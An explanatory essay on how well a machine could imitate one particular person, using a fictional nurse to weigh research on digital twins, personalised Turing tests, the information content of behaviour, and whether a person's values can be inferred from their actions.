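# Can a machine convincingly imitate a specific person? The limits of personality modelling and brain recording

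## What imitating a particular person means

A machine imitates a particular person when it writes, answers or chooses as that person would. Market researchers want such machines to stand in for survey respondents, who are slow and costly to reach. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, imagine assistants that answer e-mail in their owner's voice, and chat programs from which grandchildren could seek advice after a death. Criminals can also use such machines to pose as a relative and ask for money. Here, the *target* is the person being imitated, and a *copy* is any model built to act as the target would. The word "copy" implies nothing about whether the model is the same person or is conscious.

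The better-known problem is imitating a human in general. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do well at it. Wellyanto and colleagues report that when researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to play a certain kind of character, judges took it for the human in 73% of games. But a machine can win Turing's game without resembling any particular person. Most of what makes a message sound human is common to millions of people, so it doesn't help identify the writer. Whether a copy of a specific person succeeds depends on *person-specific information*, which is whatever data about that person add to a prediction beyond what one could guess about people in general.

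### Style, preferences and values

Ruth is a fictional district nurse, aged fifty-six. She texts in lower case without full stops and ends conversations with "right, kettle". That is her style, or how she speaks and writes. She turns down weekend shifts, walks home along the canal and buys a packet of cigarettes every Friday. Those choices are her preferences. She has tried to give up smoking four times and, if asked when she had time to think, would say that she wished she didn't want cigarettes and would vote to ban them. That is part of her values, or what she cares about on reflection.

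Suppose an engineer builds a copy of Ruth from her text messages, and a colleague asks it whether she could cover Saturday. The reply is in lower case, has no full stop and ends by mentioning the kettle, as Ruth's would, but it accepts a shift she would have refused. A second copy, built from her bank and supermarket records, correctly predicts that she will buy cigarettes on Friday, but it writes like an insurance company. Because she smokes, it also wrongly predicts that she would vote against a tobacco ban. A third copy, based on a long interview, gets the vote right but wrongly predicts that she will buy no cigarettes this Friday, because she told the interviewer she was stopping.

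Which of these failures matters depends on what the imitation is for. A fraudster needs Ruth's style and a few facts about her. If Ruth is unconscious and a doctor wants to know what treatment she would accept, he needs to know her values, and her shopping habits would mislead him.

These categories overlap, and questionnaires often mix them. Bainbridge (2006), a sociologist who worked on the problem for decades, follows a scheme from personality psychology that groups values, preferences and interests with attitudes and goals. He also notes that people may not be fully aware of their own habits, such as walking home one way when another would do as well. An interview with Ruth could therefore miss her habit of walking home by the canal.

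### From behaviour or from the brain

An engineer could imitate Ruth using her *expressed behaviour*, which is everything she says, writes or does that an observer could record from outside. Goertzel (2007), an AI researcher, described collecting everything he ever wrote, all his recorded speech and films of his behaviour, and making a program that displays the same properties. The engineer could instead map the neurons in Ruth's brain and their connections in enough detail to run a model of them on a computer. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes simulation, which mimics outward results, from *emulation*, which mimics the internal causes that produce them.

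The difference would show in a new situation. Nobody has a record of how Ruth behaves in a house fire, so a copy based on her behaviour has to guess from what she has done elsewhere and what people like her tend to do. An emulation, if anyone could make one, would not need that record, because it would reproduce whatever in her brain makes her run in or stay out.

Bainbridge suspected, "without complete confidence", that emulating the brain would transfer nobody's personality until the technology was fully mature, because it might be impossible to tell what any single connection means without modelling all the others at once. A behavioural record, by contrast, improves gradually. A mixed approach uses recordings from a living brain as extra data about the target without trying to reproduce the brain.

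Bainbridge used very long questionnaires to record individual personalities, which he called *personality capture*. For one of them, he condensed the forecasts of about 20,000 people into 2,000 distinct predictions for the year 2100, and the user rates how good and how likely each one is. By 2006 he had eleven such programs, with 22,000 items in total and two answers to each, giving 44,000 measurements of one person. In *Whole-Personality Emulation*, Bainbridge (2012) collected answers by mobile device from 3,267 Americans, in a form that artificial agents could later act on. The agents had to wait because, as he had observed in 2006, people could capture many aspects of a personality far better than they could emulate them. He advised recording those who were likely to die soon and leaving their re-animation for later. *Survival as a Digital Ghost*, a paper on how such records might outlive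 people, calls the existing tools primitive and not widely used.

Sandberg and Bostrom's report, which grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, sets out what emulating a brain would require in scanning, image processing and computing power. Bainbridge had tried to do the equivalent for behaviour. The report also ranks criteria for success, from the lowest, a parts list of the brain, to a model that people who know the target cannot tell from the original.

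Language models later supplied the half that Bainbridge lacked, the ability to write fluently on almost any subject. The remaining task is to make a model write like one particular person. Researchers now make *digital twins* by giving a language model detailed information about an individual, such as a two-hour interview or several hundred survey answers. Some enthusiasts make *sideloads* from very long written descriptions of a person's memories and habits of thought. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that simile.ai, a company that simulates people, raised $100 million from investors in February 2026.

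### How a language model takes on a person

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. Given half a conversation, it produces the rest, one word or piece of a word at a time. By default, it continues as people in general would, or as a polite assistant would.

The simplest way to make the model continue a text as Ruth would is with a *prompt*, the text it receives before it answers. A prompt can hold instructions (write as Ruth, never use bullet points), a life story and a sample of old messages. The prompt does not change the model, so the model stops imitating Ruth when the prompt is removed. Prompts also have limited room, and ten years of messages will seldom fit.

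*Retrieval* avoids this problem. Software cuts the archive into short passages, finds those closest in meaning to the current conversation and pastes them into the prompt. Wellyanto and colleagues built a copy of their lead author this way. His archive contained 434,085 messages, of which he had sent 39%. For each reply, the system added fifty passages to a prompt that also included a 2,400-word autobiography, his scores on a personality test and his notes on how he writes.

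*Fine-tuning* changes a model's internal numbers. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) gave a model people's real message conversations up to some point, then adjusted those numbers to make the reply the person had actually sent more probable. Repeating this over thousands of messages builds the person's habits into the model. The computing cost less than five dollars.

The choice of tool affects which parts of Ruth a copy reproduces well. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used one volunteer's private messages and found that fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter, while retrieval helped more with questions about opinions and preferences. Copies that combined the two did best. This is to be expected, because a fine-tuned model can drop its full stops as Ruth does but still lack any facts about weekend shifts, while a retrieval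 system can find the last six times she turned one down. Neither tool has much to work with on her views about tobacco unless she once wrote them down.

### Who judges, and for how long

Whether an imitation is convincing depends on who judges it. Guo and colleagues shuffled a volunteer's real replies among those of several copies and asked people to rank them by how plausibly they came from the volunteer. Five strangers, who had only a profile of the volunteer's work, education and background, picked one of the copies significantly more often than the real replies. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years judged the same copies and picked the real replies most often. The study used one target and a small language model, so we can infer little from it about whether the best systems could convince friends, but it does show that testing an imitation on strangers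 is no substitute for testing it on friends.

Friends also make mistakes. Shi and colleagues had people chat for three minutes with either someone they knew or a copy of that person. The best copy passed as the real person in 44% of conversations, while the real people passed in only 71%. Wellyanto and colleagues set a harder task, in which judges had to tell the target from a mutual friend pretending to be the target. After chats of up to ten minutes, the judges chose correctly in 17 of 30 rounds, a result they could easily have got by guessing.

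When the groups in that experiment were asked how they had decided, they mentioned word choice, typos, emojis, and signs of diligence or sociability, but rarely values. Values had little chance to come up, because the set topics included rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper roof and the rules forbade personal questions off the topic. Still, a friend who has only a short chat to go on will judge mostly by style.

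The person being imitated can also judge the copy. Ruth knows things about herself that no friend does, so she could catch errors that everyone else would miss. But she may also reject a prediction that is true. If she is trying to give up smoking this week and the copy predicts that she will buy cigarettes on Friday, she will think the copy is inaccurate, even if she does go on to buy them.

A statistical test avoids these weaknesses by comparing the copy's answers with answers from the target that the copy was never given. In Kinzinger and Hartmann's scoring, for instance, a copy that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the target answered 5 gets 0.833 out of 1. Such a test can cover hundreds of people and questions, but it ignores style and measures the target's values only through the questions on the questionnaire.

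The length of the test also matters, though the evidence is unclear and comes from Turing's general game. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen gave judges five minutes and, in a separate replication, fifteen, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reports that the judges correctly identified GPT-4.5 in 24% and 31% of games in two five-minute samples, and GPT-5 in 41% of the fifteen-minute games. The extra time may have helped the judges, or GPT-5 may have been worse at imitating a human.

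Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit. Their judges took about 14 minutes on average, and 36 of 37 correctly identified the machine. But the machine was GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, and the length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right.

When the target is a particular person, time probably matters for a simpler reason: some traits show less often than others. Ruth's style shows in a dozen messages, but her refusal of weekend shifts shows only when somebody asks about a weekend, and her values might come up a few times a year.

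### People do not repeat themselves exactly

If Ruth answers a hundred questions today and the same hundred in two weeks, some of her answers will differ. She may have misread a question, been in a worse mood, or never had a settled view. *Test-retest consistency* is how closely people repeat their own answers. The accuracy figures in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) imply a consistency of roughly 82% for Twin-2K-500, a set of survey answers from about 2,000 Americans. It would be odd to penalise a copy for missing answers that Ruth herself doesn't repeat, so researchers often divide the copy's accuracy by the person's consistency and call the result *normalised accuracy*.

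Kinzinger and Hartmann call people's self-consistency a ceiling, a useful term but not quite accurate, because a copy can score above it. Suppose that Ruth has a usual answer to every yes-or-no question and gives it nine times in ten, at random. Two sittings agree when she gives the usual answer twice (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or the unusual one twice (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so her consistency is 82%. A copy that always gives her usual answer will match her 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.90 / 0.82, or about 1.1. Yet it is less like Ruth in one respect, because its answers never vary. A copy that varied as she does, independently of her, would score 82%. The limit in this example is 90%, because her unusual answers are random and no amount of data would predict them.

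Some of a person's inconsistency is change over time rather than noise. When Guo and colleagues gave their best type of copy more of the volunteer's past, its wording came closer to the volunteer's until the record reached back about eight years. With older messages added, the match got slightly worse, perhaps because the volunteer had changed since then. Whoever builds a copy of Ruth therefore has to choose between Ruth at forty-six, before the first attempt to stop smoking, and Ruth at fifty-six.

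### Likeness, consciousness and identity

These tests don't measure whether a copy is conscious or whether it would be Ruth. Sandberg and Bostrom list imitation, consciousness and identity as separate criteria for an emulation. Imitation is judged by a "personalized Turing test", in which people who know the target try to tell the emulation's replies from the target's own. The consciousness criterion is whether the emulation has the kind of subjective experience the original brain would have had. The identity criterion is whether it continues the original person, so that the target would have reason to care about its future as her own. They add that it is not obvious how these criteria relate. *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human* (Bamford and Danaher, 2017) is part of a separate philosophical literature on whether a person could survive such a transfer.

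How well something imitates Ruth doesn't show whether it has experiences or whether it is Ruth. A copy might fool her sister by text for a year without experiencing anything. If a stroke damaged Ruth's speech, she might fail a comparison with her own old messages, but she would still be Ruth.

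## How much of a mind shows in behaviour

In Greg Egan's science-fiction story *Learning to Be Me* (1995), people carry a small computer called the jewel in their skulls from childhood. The jewel receives everything its owner sees, hears and feels, while a second device, the teacher, compares its thoughts with the brain's. Whenever they differ, the teacher alters the jewel until they match. In their early thirties, most people have surgeons give the jewel control of the body and discard the brain. The narrator's parents have the operation without telling him, and he notices no change in them for three years.

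The teacher in Egan's story samples neurons directly, through a fine web inside the brain. In *Closer* (1992), another of his stories about the jewel, the imitation extends "down to the level of individual neurons". An engineer might hope to get the same result by filming someone for twenty years and training a model to predict what they do next. Film provides much less information, so the engineer would have to infer everything that happens between what the person sees and what they do.

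Much of what goes on in a mind may leave almost no trace in behaviour. Suppose that Ruth, as a student nurse, took twenty pounds from a patient's purse and never told anyone. She can still picture the purse, and she has been careful with other people's money ever since. But plenty of people who never stole anything are careful too, so no observer could infer the theft from her carefulness. In the extreme case, a person in a sealed room could think for years while an observer outside learned nothing. Egan's narrator is in a similar position. When his teacher breaks down, his thoughts diverge from the brain's, and he realises that he is the jewel. He panics, but his body calmly orders pineapples and goes for a swim.

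### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses take in about a billion. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so ten bits pick out one possibility among 1,024. In an interview with The Transmitter, the researchers explained that a typist's next second of typing could be any one of roughly 1,000 strings of letters.

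Their typist is copying a handwritten manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word, that makes ten keystrokes a second. Each keystroke carries much less information than the number of keys would suggest, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. Zheng and Meister use an estimate of one bit per character:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

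Typists rely on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

Typing speed may be limited by the fingers. To check, the researchers looked at contests that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes managed about 5 bits a second, and one who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds managed about 18. Rates are higher for some everyday activities, at 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 39 for speech across seventeen languages. Ten bits a second is therefore a round figure for rates that range from about 5 to 50.

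Zheng and Meister's estimate for the senses starts with the cones, the cells in the eye that respond to coloured light. Each cone can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the six million in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion. *The restless brain* gives different figures for vision, with 10¹⁰ bits a second reaching the retina, a million leaving the eye and 100 or fewer reaching awareness. For the optic nerve, which carries signals out of the eye, Zheng and Meister's figure is up to 100 million. The figures for the stages in between are clearly very uncertain, but on either account hardly any of what enters the eye reaches awareness.

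Other neuroscientists have mostly accepted the low figure for deliberate tasks. Anthony Zador told Scientific American that the work identified an upper limit of "roughly the pace of casual typing or conversation". According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but added that the rate could be much higher if it included unconscious processes such as walking.

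His objection matters for copying. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate covers only what changes the outcome of the task. If a typist hits a key harder or blinks between letters, the text comes out the same, so neither counts. But someone copying Ruth might want these details, such as how she walks, where she pauses, and how she glances at the door when a visitor has stayed too long. A camera could record all of them, so ten bits a second doesn't limit what an observer could learn about her.

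In another way the estimate is much too high, because the typist's ten bits a second come from the manuscript. If Ruth typed out somebody else's novel, she would produce ten bits a second for weeks, but an engineer would learn little about her except that she can type. The same is true of the cube and the cards. The researchers use the correct answers to these tasks to separate signal from noise, but when everyone is aiming for the same answer, individual differences show mainly in the mistakes.

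### A lifetime of output

Suppose, all the same, that Ruth does express ten bits a second, for sixteen hours a day over sixty years:

10 bits × 57,600 seconds × 365 days × 60 years ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁰ bits

A complete record of Ruth's behaviour would take up about 1.6 gigabytes, which would fit easily on a phone. Her brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, whose strengths are thought to store memories. Zheng and Meister allow five bits for the strength of each synapse, enough to distinguish 32 levels, which gives 5 × 10¹⁴ bits in all. The record would therefore contain one bit for every 40,000 that her synapses could hold, or one for every 8,000 if her behaviour carried fifty bits a second, the top of the range.

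No such record exists for anyone. An answer on a five-point scale carries at most log₂ 5 bits (about 2.32), so a survey of five hundred such questions yields at most about 1,160 bits. The typist produces that many in under two minutes. Bainbridge's 44,000 measurements of one person would come to about 100,000 bits on the same scale, or 13 kilobytes.

A copy of Ruth doesn't need to reproduce everything her brain could store, so the gap between that capacity and what she expresses doesn't show that copying her from the outside is hopeless.

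### What Ruth shares with everyone else

Zheng and Meister themselves call the synapse figure a vast overestimate of what a brain contains. They get a tighter limit by estimating how much information could have come from its two sources, the genome and experience. The genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, even if every letter affects the brain, and people differ in only a tiny fraction of those letters. Someone who absorbed ten bits a second, day and night, for a hundred years would take in about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than four gigabytes. By this estimate, synapses could store about ten thousand times more information than the genome and experience supply.

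One could object that experience also shapes the brain without passing through attention. Zheng and Meister reply with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex partly reorganised, but they only had to learn that lines fell within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, which is log₂(180/40), or about two bits. This reply works well for the statistics of stripes but less well for Ruth's tone of voice, which she may have picked up from thousands of half-heard conversations.

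The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986) that people retain about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes one of Landauer's methods. He collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, then took a test minutes or days later. The tests were often multiple choice, so that even a vague memory would count. To allow for lucky guesses, experimenters often compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material. Landauer then divided the amount remembered by the time spent studying. The result was close to two bits a second for every kind of material, and a lifetime at that rate gives somewhat more than 10⁹ bits.

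Merkle thinks the total is probably right only to within a factor of ten, and he notes that it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. Landauer replied to Hunter's (1988) response with *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). What people remember is closer to what a copy needs than raw capacity is, though a copy of Ruth would also need her habits.

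If Landauer was roughly right, Ruth's sixty years of behaviour contain over ten times as many bits as she remembers, so the size of a mind doesn't by itself rule out a copy. An engineer still couldn't recover her memories from a record of that behaviour, because so much of it is repetition and the purse never comes up.

Other people also know much of what Ruth remembers. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates that an English-speaking adult has learned about 12.5 million bits about the language. About 12 million of those bits are for the meanings of 40,000 words, at 300 bits each, and only about 700 are for grammar. A language model has already learned English from other people's writing. Suppose that one word in a hundred means something to Ruth that it means to nobody else. At 300 bits each, those 400 words would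 take 120,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes, and they are the only part of her vocabulary that a copy would have to get from her.

| Quantity | Approximate size in bits |
|---|---|
| 500 answers on a five-point scale, at most | 1,160 |
| Knowledge of English (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 1.25 × 10⁷ |
| What an adult remembers (Landauer) | 10⁹ |
| Sixty years of behaviour at 10 bits a second | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| A century of experience at 10 bits a second (Zheng and Meister) | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
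| Capacity of the synapses (Zheng and Meister) | 5 × 10¹⁴ |

The same point answers another argument against copying from behaviour, which is that a record of someone's life before they first see a spider wouldn't show whether spiders frighten them. A model that accounts for how common the fear is would predict it anyway, and would be wrong only about people who don't mind spiders.

### Measuring person-specific information

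What matters, then, is how much the data about Ruth add to what a model already knows about people. Mollica and Piantadosi measure what a child learns by taking the uncertainty before learning and subtracting the uncertainty that remains afterwards. One can do the same for a copy. Let T be what the target will do in some situation, D the data about the target, and G what the model knows about people in general. H stands for uncertainty, in bits. Person-specific information is then

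I(T; D | G) = H(T | G) − H(T | G, D)

which mathematicians call *conditional mutual information*. The first term on the right is how unsure the model is about what Ruth will do when it knows only about people in general. The second is how unsure it still is, on average, once it has her data as well. The difference is what her data contributed.

Suppose that half of all district nurses usually accept a Saturday shift and half usually refuse, and that each gives her usual answer nine times in ten. With only this information, a model has one bit of uncertainty about whether one of them, Ruth, will accept a Saturday shift. If her old messages show that she usually refuses, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, so the messages provide 0.53 bits of information. The remaining 0.47 bits come from her own inconsistency.

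Now suppose that 99 nurses in 100 would stop to help a child who had fallen off a bicycle. The uncertainty about whether a given nurse would stop is only 0.08 bits, so data about individual nurses can't reduce it by more than that on average. A copy of Ruth would be right about this 99% of the time even if the engineer had never heard of her.

Under this definition, even a large archive may contain little information. After Ruth has refused twenty Saturdays, the twenty-first refusal adds almost nothing. A payslip showing that she is a nurse adds nothing if the model's data already includes her job. Five hundred survey answers can supply at most 1,160 bits about all her other behaviour combined. In practice they supply fewer, because people who agree with one statement tend to agree with related ones.

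Still, a few bits can be very useful. Thirty-three are enough to single out one person among the eight billion alive. If a model already contained a full description of everybody, those bits would also be enough to build a copy, because they would pick out the right description. No model contains that much, but one may contain a lot of information about people who resemble Ruth, and a short questionnaire can show which people those are. Experiments are needed to measure how much this improves predictions.

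### What a good average can hide

Suppose that once in 10,000 decisions Ruth has to choose whether to report a friend who is stealing morphine from patients. One copy of her matches her on 90% of her other decisions and chooses at random on this one, so its expected score over all 10,000 is 89.996%. A second copy does equally well on the others but is certain to match her on this one, so its expected score is 90.001%. No practical test could distinguish the copies by their average scores, but a patient might care more about that one decision than about the other 9,999.

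Person-specific information has the same weakness when averaged over everyday life. An engineer could calculate it for the morphine question alone, but would probably find nothing relevant in Ruth's messages, because her refusals of weekend shifts don't show how she would treat a friend who steals.

Filming Ruth buying cigarettes wouldn't reveal her view of a tobacco ban, but she could state it in a sentence if asked. An interviewer can also ask about situations that may never arise, so for some purposes an hour of well-chosen questions is more useful than a year of film. But Ruth may not know what she would do in a house fire, and she might lie about the purse. The hardest dispositions to copy are those that have never shown in her behaviour, that she can't or won't describe, and that vary among people otherwise like her. More film of her ordinary days won't reveal these dispositions, even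 if it helps a copy predict how she behaves on such days.

If the memory of the purse would never affect anything Ruth says or does, a copy that lacks it could still imitate her perfectly. Someone who wanted her memories to survive would still care about the loss. If a detective asked about the purse, the missing memory would affect the imitation too.

### Recording the thinking itself

A more direct approach is to have people record their thoughts. In a *think-aloud protocol*, a participant says whatever comes to mind while working on a task. In *thought sampling*, a beeper goes off at random moments and the participant notes what was in mind just before it. The narrator of Egan's *Closer* would fail a test of this kind on his partner, because he rarely knows what she would say if someone interrupted her and asked what she had been thinking. He also believes that a running commentary from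 her would be useless to him, since he wants to know what it is like to be her. It could still help an engineer building a copy, who only needs to predict her.

Many people feel that their inner life is far richer than anything they could express as it happens, but Zheng and Meister call this an illusion. They argue that a person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, and so feels able to have them all at once, when the thoughts actually come one at a time. If so, Ruth thinks silently about as slowly as she talks, and she does not have a great deal of unspoken thought to record. That would weaken the case against copying from behaviour. But their measurements come from tasks with correct answers, and they accept that a rate for dreaming would be hard even to define, so their claim about inner life goes well beyond the evidence.

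Spoken thoughts can be worth recording even at ten bits a second. At one bit per character, a person thinking aloud at 160 words a minute produces about 800 bits a minute, which exceeds the information in the five-hundred-question survey within a minute and a half. Some of that information would also be hard to get any other way. When Ruth refuses a Saturday shift, she might have a bad back, dislike the ward manager or simply want more money. Her refusal alone isn't enough for a copy to predict whether double pay would change her mind, but a record of her reasons might be.

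Thought sampling works better for common thoughts than for rare ones. Suppose Ruth remembers the purse for one minute a week and her beeper goes off six times a day. She is awake for 6,720 minutes a week and hears 42 beeps, so a beep would catch the memory on average once every 160 weeks, or about three years. Even then, she might write down a different thought.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, offered $200,000 in prizes for the first pieces of a large dataset of written thoughts. Each piece would record a text adventure, a game in which an author acting as "dungeon master" tells a player what happens in an imaginary world. The author would also write down the thinking behind the story, such as what the player was probably paying attention to and where the tension in the plot lay. The *Visible Thoughts Project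 and Bounty Announcement* required thoughts that helped produce the story, not explanations added afterwards.

By March 2023, MIRI had dropped its $20,000 prizes and was offering new contributors $10 a step. It closed the project in May 2024. *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) says the institute had considered the idea promising but a long shot. MIRI had hoped that a bounty of more than $1 million would attract someone who could build an organisation to produce the data.

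MIRI wanted models that showed more of their inner workings and was not trying to copy the authors. The thoughts an author writes for a fee, on behalf of a fictional narrator, may also differ from the author's everyday thoughts. To use the method on Ruth, an engineer would have to persuade her to write down her own thoughts for months or years. If each waking minute counted as one step, a year would cost about $3.5 million at MIRI's later rate.

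## Whether behaviour reveals what a person values

Even if an engineer knew exactly what Ruth would do and say in every possible situation, he couldn't deduce what she wants. Her behaviour depends both on what she wants and on how well she goes about getting it. When she buys cigarettes, she may be getting what she wants or making a mistake, and the purchase looks the same either way.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this problem into a theorem. A *policy*, in their terms, is a complete list of what someone does in each situation. A *reward function* gives every action in every situation a number for how much the person wants it. The *planner* is whatever turns those wants into actions, including all the person's biases and lapses. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, then

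p(R) = π

The engineer knows only π, so he has one equation with two unknowns. It is like knowing that two numbers add up to ten and trying to work out the first.

### Four readings of a packet of cigarettes

Every Friday, Ruth can buy cigarettes in the shop or walk past. At home that evening, she can say that she wishes she hadn't bought them or say nothing. She buys them every week and then says she regrets it. At least four pairs of planner and reward produce this policy.

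| Reading | How she chooses (planner) | What she wants (reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the action with the highest reward | Buying 1, walking past 0; voicing regret 1, silence 0 |
| Anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Buying −1, walking past 0; voicing regret −1, silence 0 |
| Indifferent | Buys and voices regret, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything |
| Ordinary | Gives later harm only half its weight, and says what she thinks | Relief from craving 0.3, later harm −0.5 |

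On the ordinary reading, buying seems worth 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05 to her in the shop, so she buys. If she gave the harm its full weight, buying would be worth 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and she wouldn't buy. By the evening only the harm remains, so she regrets buying.

The smoker's stated regret doesn't rule out the rational reading, because speaking is behaviour too. Perhaps she enjoys both smoking and the sympathy she gets for complaining about it.

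How a friend would try to help her depends on which reading the friend accepts. A friend who accepted the rational reading would buy her a carton of cigarettes, while one who accepted the ordinary reading would buy her nicotine patches. On the indifferent reading, nothing anyone did for her would matter to her. A friend who accepted the anti-rational reading would also buy patches, but if they applied that reading to the rest of her life, they would sign her up for every weekend shift and keep her away from the canal.

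The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner returns the policy whatever the reward, which proves the theorem. So even if we knew everything Ruth does, we could not rule out any set of wants.

Researchers already knew of milder forms of ambiguity. Doubling every reward leaves a person's priorities unchanged, so the scale doesn't matter. If several sets of wants explain what a rational person does, an observer can narrow them down by watching that person in enough different environments. More watching won't help here, because the engineer already knows what Ruth would do in every environment.

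### Why the simplest reading may be the wrong one

The anti-rational reading seems too contrived to take seriously. Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits their data, a rule known as Occam's razor, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule doesn't favour the ordinary reading. They measure the complexity of something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which mathematicians call its *Kolmogorov complexity*.

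Their argument starts from the fact that a program containing Ruth's planner and reward needs very little extra code to produce her policy, since it only has to apply the planner to the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But an engineer who has the policy can build each of the contrived readings from it in a few lines. The rational reading gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and its planner picks the action with the highest reward. The anti-rational reading puts a minus sign in front of both that planner and that reward. The indifferent reading sets every reward to zero, and its planner follows the policy. All three are therefore about as simple as a reading can be.

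They argue that the ordinary reading has to contain more, because it separates Ruth's mistakes from her wants. If she pays extra for chocolate that tastes better, that isn't a mistake. But in one experiment they cite, people's offers for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, which is surely a mistake. A full account of Ruth would have to specify how strongly such irrelevant numbers affect her offers, and why they might affect her offers for chocolate more than those for wine. The policy records only what she pays, so it contains none of this.

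This last step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture. A long description can still be the shortest one available. If Ruth's brain really does weigh her wants against each other and sometimes makes mistakes, the shortest program for her behaviour might do the same. The contrived readings would then be slightly longer, because they would have to include that program.

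Even then, adding two minus signs would reverse the ordinary reading, so that Ruth wants everything she seems to avoid and reliably fails to get it. The programs for the two readings would differ by only a couple of characters, so a preference for short programs could hardly separate them. Her brain may also contain nothing that corresponds neatly to a planner and a reward, in which case the shortest program would contain neither.

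### Adding assumptions about mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann propose getting around this problem by adding assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable choice. They call these *normative assumptions*, and the theorem implies that observation alone can't supply them.

Armstrong argues that a few obvious examples are not enough to identify what a person values. When he posted a plainer version of the argument online, a reader objected that one ordinary morning ruled out the anti-rational reading, because the reader had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself or herself. Armstrong replied that any particular reading is easy to rule out, but that a vast number of others remain. He argued that someone who adds enough examples to exclude them all has in effect written out the right answer by hand.

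*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested how useful such assumptions are. The researchers simulated agents that moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents had a bias, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The researchers trained a neural network on 8,000 demonstrations to infer both how an agent planned and which rewards it was pursuing. They then calculated how much actual reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the network's estimates of the rewards.

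For an agent with no bias, a network that started by assuming the agent was nearly rational achieved 88.5% of the maximum. A network without that assumption achieved 2.6%, which means it had learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted. Yet when the researchers rearranged the walls, the second network predicted the agent's moves better, with 72.4% correct against 63.6%.

A wrong assumption about how an agent makes choices can be as harmful as no assumption. When an agent chose partly at random and the network treated it as perfectly rational, the score fell to 8.5%. These were simple simulated agents, so the percentages are weak evidence about people, but they show that a model can predict someone well and still be useless as a guide to what they want.

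For some biases, even the right assumption isn't enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied agents that, like many people, give too much weight to the present. In their example, joining a gym costs 1, exercising costs 16 and the benefit afterwards is worth 30. The agent divides each amount by one plus the number of steps until it arrives. Before joining, the whole plan looks worthwhile:

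−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once the agent has paid, exercising is immediate and the plan looks bad:

−16 + 30/2 = −1

So the agent joins the gym but then goes home. Ruth might pay for a stop-smoking course and skip it for the same reason. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer generally can't tell from such agents' behaviour what is best for them to do, even knowing how they discount the future.

A known bias can also make it easier to infer what someone wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of what they want, so an observer learns nothing about their wants. An optimist risks falling in to reach the larger reward, so their direction shows which reward is larger. But the observer has to know that the person is an optimist, which is another assumption about how they choose.

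### Borrowing the assumptions people share

Ruth's friends would have no difficulty saying that she wants to stop smoking and keeps giving in. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people can often tell what someone was trying to do even when the attempt fails. The theorem applies to friends as much as to engineers, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must already share some normative assumptions.

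A language model can supply the assumptions the theorem requires, because it has learned from many passages in which people describe one another as weak-willed, mistaken or sincere. If someone describes Ruth's Fridays to a chatbot and asks what she wants, it will probably give the ordinary interpretation. But the engineer still has to decide that common human judgement is the right standard, and that judgement varies. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational response to a puzzle about risk. Ruth's manager and her sister might well disagree about whether refusing weekend shifts is a mistake.

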